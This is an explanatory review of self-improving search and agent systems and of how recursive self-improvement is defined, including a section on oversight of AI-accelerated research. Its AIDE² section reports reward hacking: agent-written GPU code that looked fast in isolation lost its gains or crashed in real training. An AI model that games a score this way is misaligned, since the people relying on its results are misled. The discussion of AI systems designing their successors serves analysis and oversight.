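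The size of the effect again depends on a weak starting point. The initial task agent scored zero on grading because of its output format, while a random choice among the four grades would be right 25% of the time. The transferred meta agent had to find the formatting fix again because the researchers had removed every earlier edit to the task agent. It was evidently much better at finding such problems. In the earlier runs, the meta agents had added code to record the scores of past versions, and files of notes about what had gone wrong. According to one note, a version had become too harsh on papers, and according to a later one, a correction had gone too far and led to 94% acceptance.

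The advantage shrank when the untrained meta agent could also edit itself. After 200 rounds on the grading task, hyperagents that started from transferred agents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Experience from other tasks helped early on, but there is no clear evidence that it improved the final result. Zhang and colleagues report that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

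### A learned rule for picking parents

In another experiment, hyperagents could also edit the rule that picks parents from the archive. This experiment is the most relevant to the choice between learned and fixed search methods, because the rule decides which configuration, here a whole program, the search works on next. The score is the average over paper review and reward design, with five runs per method.

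| Rule for picking parents | Median test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Random at first, then rewritten by the hyperagents | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Handcrafted formula | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The medians suggest that the learned rule did better than random choice and worse than the formula, but the intervals overlap so much that even this order is uncertain. The rewritten rules grew complicated, with bonuses for diversity, recency and past success, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made them fragile. The learned rule was also at a disadvantage because it began as random choice and had to improve during the same run that was used to evaluate it. A fairer test would freeze the best rule from one run and use it from the first round of another.

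### Seven accepted rewrites in AIDE²

AIDE² starts from a simple research agent that grows a tree of programs. The agent can draft a new program, debug a broken one or improve a working one, and it always chooses the program with the highest score to improve. In the main run, a different agent, which Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years, made every edit, and an accepted rewrite became the next agent to be edited. The human-built agent used Claude Opus 4.7 to write the edits, while the edited agents ran on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash.

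Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the agent in use on the public scores and were rejected only because of their private scores.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop with 99 worthless proposals would still accept 4.2 of them on average, if the noise in each score is independent. Under the same assumptions, seven or more acceptances would occur about 11% of the time, and the two shorter lists from AIDE²'s other runs, with two and four acceptances, are in line with noise. The rise of 0.075 is harder to explain by noise, because each grade would need a standard deviation of about 0.03.

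Results on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection are more convincing. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains Kaggle competitions, and FML-Bench contains research codebases. The WeatherBench 2 task is to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting model. The table gives mean scores with standard errors, and higher scores are better.

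| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent accepted at step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Agent accepted at step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

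The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, by more than two standard errors each time. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent did no better than the starting one. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the difference between the final and human-built agents is too small to tell which is better. On WeatherBench 2, the final agent leads by about two standard errors, but that result comes from one task with three seeds. Most of the progress came early, and the rewrites after step 47 clearly helped only on ALE-Bench.

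The final agent's code also helped other language models. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per attempt, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final agent's code, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting agent's code. On MLE-Bench, the final agent's code made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

Much of the gain may come from shorter prompts. The starting agent put its full history into each prompt for a draft or improvement, so prompts grew until some runs exceeded the model's limit and stopped. The final agent uses a short summary instead and adds recent error messages only when at least 15% of its programs have failed. By the end of a run, its prompts were 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, which leaves more of a fixed budget for further attempts. Srikanth and colleagues did not test the changes one by one. At least one part of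 the final agent, a rule meant to avoid picking lucky scores, never changed a choice when they replayed it on the held-out runs.

*Reward hacking*, the pursuit of a high score without the result it is meant to measure, also became less common. Agents wrote faster code for graphics processors and saw only how fast each piece ran in isolation. The researchers then used the code to train a complete model. They counted a case as reward hacking if code that had appeared faster lost more than half of its speed gain in training, or crashed. The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% (12 cases) at step 85, compared with 39% (15 cases) for the human-built agent.

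The selection grade did not measure this behaviour, so the fall was a side effect. AIDE² added an instruction to every request for code, reminding the model that solutions would be scored on private data and that it should prefer ones that generalise. This instruction probably contributed to the fall, but nobody tested it alone, so the cause is still unknown.

### The ignition test

A better research agent should in principle be better at editing research agents, since that is also a research task. Srikanth and colleagues checked this with what they call an *ignition test*. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Both began by editing the step-47 agent, and each completed three runs of 50 steps.

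The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent as the editor and 0.782 with the human-built agent. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade after roughly 20 steps and the human-built agent after roughly 40, so the step-47 agent may learn faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive because the runs varied too much, and more runs would have been too expensive.

The result is compatible with a useful advantage for either editor. It suggests that an agent produced by the loop can take over the outer role without an obvious loss, which is of some value given the two years of work that went into the human-built agent. The human-built agent is not an earlier version of the step-47 agent, so a tie between them doesn't show how much the step-47 agent improved. Comparing the step-47 agent with the original starting agent as editors would better show whether the rewrites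 themselves improved the ability to edit.

Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, but only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points with equal budgets.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports such a comparison with a positive result. Its system began from the same starting point in both conditions and used either the original improvement procedure or one that it kept rewriting, with equal budgets and hidden test data. After five rounds, the average gain was 26.2 points with the rewritten procedure and 20.7 with the original, and the gap had widened in every round. As with the ignition test, the significance of the 5.5-point difference depends on how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

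### Better code or more attempts

A rewritten agent can also score higher simply because the rewriting process gave it more attempts at the same tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. A *harness* is the code around a language model that controls its prompts, tools and memory. One method used its budget on five versions of the harness, while another kept the harness fixed and made five independent attempts at each task.

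Without access to the tasks' tests, the original harness solved 68.2% of tasks in a single attempt, averaged over three language models. Letting the model pick the best of five attempts raised this to 72.3%, while the evolved harness solved 67.4%. When the tests could be used to identify a successful attempt, five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of tasks, and five with evolving harnesses solved 79.0%. The evolved harnesses also helped little on tasks outside the set used to develop them.

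Rewriting did help with long computer games. At equal budgets, adapting the harness to each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on EdgeBench. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the games' unfamiliar rules and detailed feedback, which give an outer loop more to learn from than a list of passed and failed tasks.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides the gain from an evolved harness into overfitting, extra computation during use, and a remainder that may generalise. The first two explained a large share of the gain in many settings. Testing on held-out tasks alone cannot separate the effect of extra computation from the remainder, because a harness that makes more attempts per task will also score better on new tasks.

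AIDE² is fairly well protected against the objection that a new agent wins just by using more resources, because its held-out comparisons capped either the money or the number of steps per run. The hyperagents experiments matched only the number of rounds, so an evolved agent could make more calls to its language model in each one. Neither comparison includes the resources used to find the new agent. For hyperagents, a 100-round run on paper review and reward design used about 84 million tokens, 33 million for the edits and the rest for testing. Someone with only a few tasks would probably do better to use that many tokens on repeated attempts.

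### Why the rewrites look familiar

The outer loops often arrive at rules that textbooks already contain. The most frequent is the *upper confidence bound* (UCB), a rule for bandit problems that picks the option with the highest value of

average score + c · √(ln N / n)

where N is the total number of attempts, n is the number spent on this option, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 0.1 and the search has made 100 attempts. An option with an average of 0.75 after 60 attempts gets 0.778, and one with an average of 0.70 after five attempts gets 0.796, so the rule picks the second. As with expected improvement in Bayesian optimisation, uncertainty counts in an option's favour.

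| Known rule | Where it appeared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UCB and other bandit rules | Bilevel Autoresearch | Gain of 0.011, about the same as the plain loop |
| | Hyperagents, in all five runs with an editable parent rule | No better than the handcrafted formula |
| | AIDE², to choose among five styles of drafting | Part of the final agent |
| | AIDE², in a version that also uses the variance of scores | Rejected, 0.080 below the agent in use |
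| Tabu search | Bilevel Autoresearch | Gain of 0.065, through the smaller batch |
| Separate populations with occasional exchange | AIDE² | Rejected, 0.021 below |
| A choice between refining and restarting | AIDE² | Rejected, 0.078 below |
| A new branch from the best solution every five steps | AIDE² | Part of the final agent |

The recurrence mainly reflects what the language models already knew. Qu and Lu's prompt suggested whole fields to borrow from, including combinatorial optimisation and Bayesian optimisation, so it came close to suggesting tabu search. The hyperagents had no such hint, as their starting instruction was only to modify any part of the codebase, but UCB still appeared within the first few rounds of every run, before the system could have collected much evidence for it. All five runs probably drew UCB from the model's training data, so they should not count as five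 independent discoveries that it works well. Shuffling the scores given to the outer loop would test this.

This makes the outer loop look more like a flexible version of Rice's algorithm selection than like an inventor. The language model draws on many known methods and adapts one to the code at hand, and measured results determine whether it is kept. This is still useful, because human engineers also work mostly by combining known methods, and the right choice is hard to guess. For example, AIDE² kept one bandit rule and rejected another that looks more sophisticated. Some details, such as the 15% threshold for showing error messages, do not come from textbooks.

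The models that did the rewriting all date from April 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones may depart from known methods more often. None of the three studies includes the obvious baseline, in which a person spends an afternoon adding UCB, tabu search or a shorter prompt to the original agent, although the human-built agent in AIDE² and the handcrafted parent rule in the hyperagents experiments come close. A builder who already has a search procedure can try those additions first, since testing each one takes only a few searches, before running a loop that needs hundreds.

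## Whether learned search counts as recursive self-improvement

A search system that learns from its own results gets better at searching. Some builders call this recursive self-improvement, but the term more often refers to an AI system that designs its own successors. Whether learned search qualifies depends on the definition, so it helps to test each one on the same example. Suppose an AutoML service uses a ranker to search 100 new datasets a month. At the end of each month, the service adds the new runs to its history and trains a new ranker with the same script. The new ranker replaces the old one if it passes a fixed acceptance test.

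### Definitions applied to one ranker

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The monthly ranker falls short of this. It may get better at choosing XGBoost settings for patient records, but that doesn't enable it to design rankers.

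Even for a very general machine, Good's conclusion depends on how much each gain in intelligence adds to the ability to design. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers called the necessary assumption the "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The ignition test of AIDE² examined something similar on a small scale and was inconclusive.

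Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since 1987 on programs that learn how to learn. *MetaGPT* (2023) summarises the aim: a system should learn from experience, learn better learning algorithms from its experience of learning, and so on, limited only by computability and physics. The most complete version of this idea is the Gödel machine, which must prove that a change to its code is useful before making it. According to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), the proof must show that switching to the new program now would bring higher utility than keeping the current one and continuing to look for something better. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

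Schmidhuber contrasts this with traditional learning algorithms, which improve a policy but can't change themselves. The service's training script is an algorithm of that kind. *Gödel Agent* (2024) expresses the difference in symbols. In ordinary meta-learning,

πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ)

where π is the policy (here the ranker), r is the feedback it receives, and I is the algorithm that updates it. A self-referential system updates both the policy and the algorithm:

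(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ)

In the monthly service, I is the same every month, so the ranker doesn't meet Schmidhuber's standard either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gave the term a narrower meaning. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) distinguished the problem a mind is working on, its knowledge, the algorithms it thinks with, and the process that produced those algorithms, which in humans was natural selection. Recursion starts when an AI system's ordinary task is to redesign its own thinking algorithms. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks an AI system for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and the system can install the result in its own code because it uses such a method itself. He contrasted this with the invention of farming, which supported more inventors but left their brains unchanged. The economist Robin Hanson replied that earlier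 kinds of growth had also opened up new ways to grow, and that the question was how similar those cases were.

The ranker fails this test too, because none of its tasks is about ranking, but it would be easy to add one. A neural ranker has its own training settings, such as learning rate and number of layers. If the service let the current ranker choose those settings for the next one, the ranker's ordinary work would include improving its successor. With a complete table of past scores, testing each choice would take only a short training session and some lookups.

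Recent policy definitions are often looser. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems contributing to their own improvement. Their taxonomy covers activity relevant to recursive self-improvement, which suits a subject with many borderline cases. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) cover systems ranging from those that revise their own outputs to those that carry out AI research. The ranker fits RAND's broad description in a weak sense, because it contributes to its own improvement by choosing the runs that its successor learns from.

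The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* sets a stricter standard. An AI system must improve its architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then use the improved version to make further improvements in a compounding loop. Whether improvements compound has to be measured, since retraining on a schedule doesn't establish that they do.

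*The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives the broadest reading, describing a loop across AI research as a whole in which tools speed up research and researchers use the results to build better tools. AutoML is at the routine end of this loop. On this reading, Bayesian optimisation belongs to the loop as much as a learned ranker does, so the definition doesn't distinguish learned search from fixed search.

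### The part that people still set

One argument against counting the ranker as recursive self-improvement is that people chose its inputs, its loss, its training algorithm and the rule for accepting a new version, and these stay the same as the ranker changes. If the loss ignores computing time, the fiftieth ranker will ignore it just as the first did. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) calls a system self-improving, but not recursively so, if the thing being improved changes while the procedure that improves it stays fixed.

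People write the search rule for Bayesian optimisation directly, whereas a ranker gets its search rule from a fixed procedure that people also write.

Some experiments suggest that a fixed upper level holds a system back. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes one with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive of coding agents that edit their own code. Gains tapered off quickly when the starting agent made every edit, but continued when improved agents did the editing. *MetaSkill-Evolve* gives a possible explanation, which is that a fixed improver stalls when repeated failures have a cause that its way of diagnosing problems can't reveal. A ranker could get stuck in the same way if its inputs don't record whether a table's rows are in time order. It may keep recommending unsuitable models for time-ordered tables, however often the script retrains it.

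### What the ranker changes for its successor

The case for counting the ranker as recursive self-improvement is that its results change how it searches next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes to test for recursion by checking whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. The ranker arguably passes, because the runs that February's ranker chose partly determined the weights of March's ranker, which chooses the next runs.

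A ranker can also lead to better successors without being the best ranker now. *MetaSkill-Evolve* calls the rate at which a version produces stronger descendants its "meta-productivity", and treats this as separate from its current score. Suppose ranker A has an average regret of 0.120 and its runs lead to a successor with 0.118. Ranker B has a regret of 0.125, but it tries more varied configurations and leads to a successor with 0.110. An ordinary acceptance test would choose A because its current regret is lower, even though a builder who looked one generation ahead would choose B.

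However, influence on later choices is too weak a criterion by itself. Bayesian optimisation also changes its next choice after every run, and hardly anybody calls that recursive self-improvement. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve repeatedly generate programs and keep the better ones, but the survey calls them precursors rather than complete examples because their rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating programs stay largely fixed. To count as recursive, the changes should make the system better at improving, which is the hardest of the three testable claims about learned search.

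### Weights, code and Meta^n

The distinction between rankers, which change only numbers, and agents like AIDE², which change code, is hard to maintain when a model is expressive. OptFormer can imitate any of seven search algorithms on request, and the recurrent network that learned to optimise functions holds its entire search rule in its weights. Retraining such a network could change its behaviour far more than many edits to a program would. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* mentions a more extreme case from 2022, in which Kazuki Irie and colleagues built a weight matrix that modifies itself, including the weights that generate later changes. They left a dedicated measurement of self-improvement to future work.

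The strength of this reply depends on the model. The linear ranker has one weight for each earlier task, and no choice of those weights would make it restart a stuck search. Even a very flexible network usually cannot change the program that trains it. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the procedure that makes the changes, which may consist of weights or code, can itself change.

If recursive self-improvement required that everything could change, nothing would qualify, because every working system keeps something fixed. The hyperagents experiments kept the language model, the tasks and the scoring fixed, and AIDE² kept its acceptance rule fixed. Even a Gödel machine starts with given hardware, and its first rewrite must be useful according to the utility function and axioms that its designers supplied.

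*Meta^n*, a system from August 2026, keeps the improver fixed on purpose. Its argument is that systems that edit themselves have to leave part of their editing machinery untouched to stay stable, which in practice limits them to about two levels. Meta^n applies one unchanging operation to its own products instead. Envisioning's *Meta^n (recursive self-improvement through emergent depth)* describes the steps:

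1. The operation reads the code of the existing problem-solver and the records of its attempts.
2. It writes a new layer, which consists of a strategy to apply before solving and a library of helper functions.
3. It then reads the enlarged system, including the new layer, and writes another.
4. The process continues until it converges.

With two different language models, Meta^n did better than earlier self-improving agents on all eight benchmark families. It was the only method to score above zero on ARC-AGI-2.

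These results count against the idea that a fixed improver must soon stall. They don't show that each layer makes the next one easier to find, and a process that runs until it converges will eventually stop producing useful changes. Meta^n is also structured much like the monthly ranker, since each repeats one operation on a growing input. The main difference is that Meta^n can write new strategies and functions, while the service's script always produces the same kind of ranker. A fixed part therefore can't be what disqualifies the ranker as recursive self-improvement. Better reasons are its narrow range and the lack of evidence that its improvements compound.

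### The most that better ranking can save

That narrow range puts a ceiling on the gains. Suppose a fixed method needs 200 runs to find the best configuration in a set. A perfect ranker would put that configuration first and need only one run, so the largest possible saving is a factor of

200 / 1 = 200

The perfect ranker would still find the same configuration, so the hospital's final model would be no more accurate. Progress would also end quickly. If each new ranker halved the number of runs, the eighth would reach the limit.

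In the TabArena search across 23 algorithms, the best learned method had an average regret of 12.19, on a scale where the median configuration scores 100 and a perfect ranker would score 0. A sequence of better rankers could therefore reduce average regret by at most another 12.19 points on that list.

A faster search may also make little difference to a larger project. If choosing configurations takes 20% of a project's computing time, a perfect ranker would speed up the whole project by a factor of

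1 / (0.80 + 0.20 / 200) ≈ 1.25

Better final models require better configurations to choose from. New model families can provide them, but a ranker doesn't create model families. Agents that write code can go beyond a fixed list, so the best models they could produce are better, though nobody knows by how much.

### When reinvested savings compound

Below the ceiling, the runs that a ranker saves can pay for a better ranker. Suppose a new ranker saves 10 runs on each task. With 100 tasks a month, it frees 1,000 runs in its first month, and the service uses them to extend its run history. Let gₙ be the additional saving per task from the n-th new ranker. If each saving leads to the next in a constant proportion k, then

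gₙ₊₁ = k · gₙ

If the 1,000 extra runs in the history save another 5 runs per task, k is 0.5. The table starts from a saving of 10 runs per task and assumes a fixed method that needs 200, so the total saving can't exceed 199 runs per task.

| k | Additional saving from each new ranker | What happens to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, … | It approaches 20 and stops growing |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10, … | It grows steadily and reaches the ceiling with the 20th ranker |
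| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, … | It accelerates and reaches the ceiling with the ninth ranker |

This calculation assumes that the service reinvests only the first month's savings from each new ranker and then passes the benefit on to its users. If it reinvested all savings every month, and 1,000 extra runs always saved another 5 runs per task, the total would grow by half each month, from 10 to 15 to 22.5 and so on. Even a modest return compounds if it stays constant, but that isn't possible near the ceiling, where there is almost nothing left to save.

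The main question is therefore how quickly the return falls. The same condition appears in economic models of AI research. Cunningham quotes a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth becomes explosive if feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The limited evidence from search systems suggests that returns do fall. Methods based on average rankings gained little from more than about 16 past tasks, and hyperagents levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

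Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI system either to flatline or to take off, since steady progress would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. He compared the threshold to that of a nuclear chain reaction, where each neutron leads to slightly fewer or slightly more than one new neutron. He also doubted that simple equations could describe such a system. A ranker seems more likely to follow a third pattern, in which gains accelerate while the history is short and then fade as the ranker approaches the best possible order.

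### EURISKO's heuristics for finding heuristics

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO is one of the best-known early attempts to build a program that improves its own search methods. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to pieces of LISP code. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) attributes AM's eventual failure to its inability to find new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the fields it had opened up. The obvious remedy was to treat heuristics as another subject for the program to explore.

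At first this didn't work, because the small changes that had often turned one mathematical concept into another almost always turned a good heuristic into a useless one. Lenat therefore designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, so that a small change usually produced another meaningful heuristic. EURISKO made no basic distinction between rules about a subject and rules about rules, and a heuristic could work on other heuristics.

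EURISKO's best-known results came from a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts for the game by hand. EURISKO then tested designs in simulated battles and adjusted the value it gave to each component. For example, it lowered its rating of energy guns as it became clear that enough armour made a ship immune to them. Its fleet won a national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won again in 1982.

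EURISKO's victories show that it could find strong designs, but not how much of its success came from heuristics it had improved itself rather than ones Lenat had written. Lenat also stored the program's control code in a form that EURISKO could modify, but reports that such changes "always resulted in bugs". Testing a new heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because it might require creating and testing a dozen concepts. The same problem arises in today's outer loops when scoring one edit requires running whole searches.

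In Yudkowsky's account, EURISKO improved some of its heuristics for making heuristics, these made a few further improvements, and then progress stalled. That would correspond to a k below 1. Independent evidence is scarce, and *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) reports no known confirmation of Lenat's results.

### Optimisers that trained one another

Learned optimisers such as VeLO offer a more natural route to recursive self-improvement, because they are neural networks that train other neural networks and so could in principle help to train their own successors. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) took a first step by using a finished learned optimiser to train new ones from scratch, and compared this to a compiler that can compile its own code.

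Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, went further and began without a working optimiser. The experiment had three layers:

1. Learned optimisers trained ordinary networks on many tasks, including image classification and language modelling.
2. Other learned optimisers from the same population of ten adjusted the first ones to make them better at those tasks.
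3. About every three hours, a selection program compared two of the ten on 100 tasks. It kept the better one's parameters, along with the optimiser that had been training it, and sometimes tried a different trainer.

All ten learned optimisers started with random parameters, and early on they learned slowly or failed completely. After some days they matched Adam, a standard hand-designed optimiser, when Adam used one learning rate for all tasks. As they improved, their own training sped up, and they eventually outperformed Adam even when the researchers tuned its learning rate separately for each task. The experiment took ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, or about 120 million core-hours.

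This is a better example of recursion than the monthly ranker, because the optimisers being trained also did the training. The evidence for compounding is still incomplete. Metz and colleagues measured success on the kinds of task used in training, and they did not run a matching population with Adam as the trainer, so it is unclear how much of the acceleration came from self-training. People also wrote the selection program, which stayed the same throughout.

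### Where the main systems stand

Three properties distinguish these systems better than a yes-or-no label: what changes, what feeds into the next change, and whether anyone has shown that gains compound. Some systems are still hard to classify. For example, *Recursa* (2026) edits a problem-solver's instructions and skills, and stores reflections on its edits to guide later ones. Its memory can therefore change how it makes improvements even if its editing code stays the same. In the table, "compounding" means that earlier gains make later ones larger or reduce the resources they require.

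| System | What changes | What feeds into the next change | Has anyone shown compounding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | The surrogate, within one task | Scores from that task | No, because it starts afresh on each task |
| Ranker with monthly retraining | The ranker's weights | Runs that earlier rankers chose | No |
| Meta^n | Layers of strategy and code around a solver | The code and records of all earlier layers | No, though it made gains before converging |
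| EURISKO | Heuristics, including those that edit heuristics | How useful each heuristic had been | No |
| Self-trained optimisers | Optimisers, including those that do the training | Better optimisers train the next ones | Training sped up, but without a control |
| AIDE² | A research agent's code | Grades of earlier versions | The ignition test was inconclusive |
| Hyperagents | An agent's code, including the part that makes edits | An archive of earlier versions | Some evolved editors were better at improving, but progress levelled off |
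| MetaRSI | How the system diagnoses failures and proposes changes | Results of earlier changes | Its lead over a fixed procedure grew in each of five rounds |

The evidence for MetaRSI and hyperagents is the most direct, because both studies compared an altered improvement procedure with the original. However, a growing lead isn't quite the same as compounding, because the changing procedure can extend its lead each round even while its own gains shrink.

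The table does not include a ranker that chooses its successor's training settings. A builder could compare a chain of such rankers with a matching chain in which the original ranker always chooses the settings. If the first chain had a lasting advantage, that would be evidence that better rankers are also better at producing rankers.

### Why the line matters for oversight

The definition of recursive self-improvement affects which systems a rule or a company's safety commitment would cover. Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted by Cunningham, describes two readings. In the "maximalist" one, an AI system can autonomously design its own successor. In the "prosaic" one, AI produces a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories. A rule based on the maximalist reading would probably cover nothing today, since Sarma and colleagues found that no disclosed system sets its own research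 agenda or designs its own successors. A rule covering every system that learns from its own results would include ordinary tuning software.

Recent evidence fits the prosaic reading better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment in November 2026 after spending about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. Its main estimate, quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. People still controlled the research, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

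Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the 1.9-fold rise in the pace of progress. People may overestimate such effects, and faster work on individual tasks doesn't speed up everything else by the same amount. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about the estimates, so outsiders can't examine them fully.

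Sarma and colleagues note that AI laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research AI performs, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their progress comes from AI-generated ideas. They also describe a security problem that exists even if AI's improvements to AI don't compound. Research agents inside a laboratory can have access to its most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised an agent could subtly influence later AI systems. A ranker that can only choose from a list of configurations poses much less of this risk than an agent that can rewrite training code.

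Neither RAND nor METR measures the effect of learned rankers separately. METR's estimate covers all the ways AI helps Anthropic's researchers, from writing code to planning experiments, and better configuration search could account for a large or negligible part of it. A laboratory could measure the effect of its rankers by comparing them with a fixed method on a random share of its searches.
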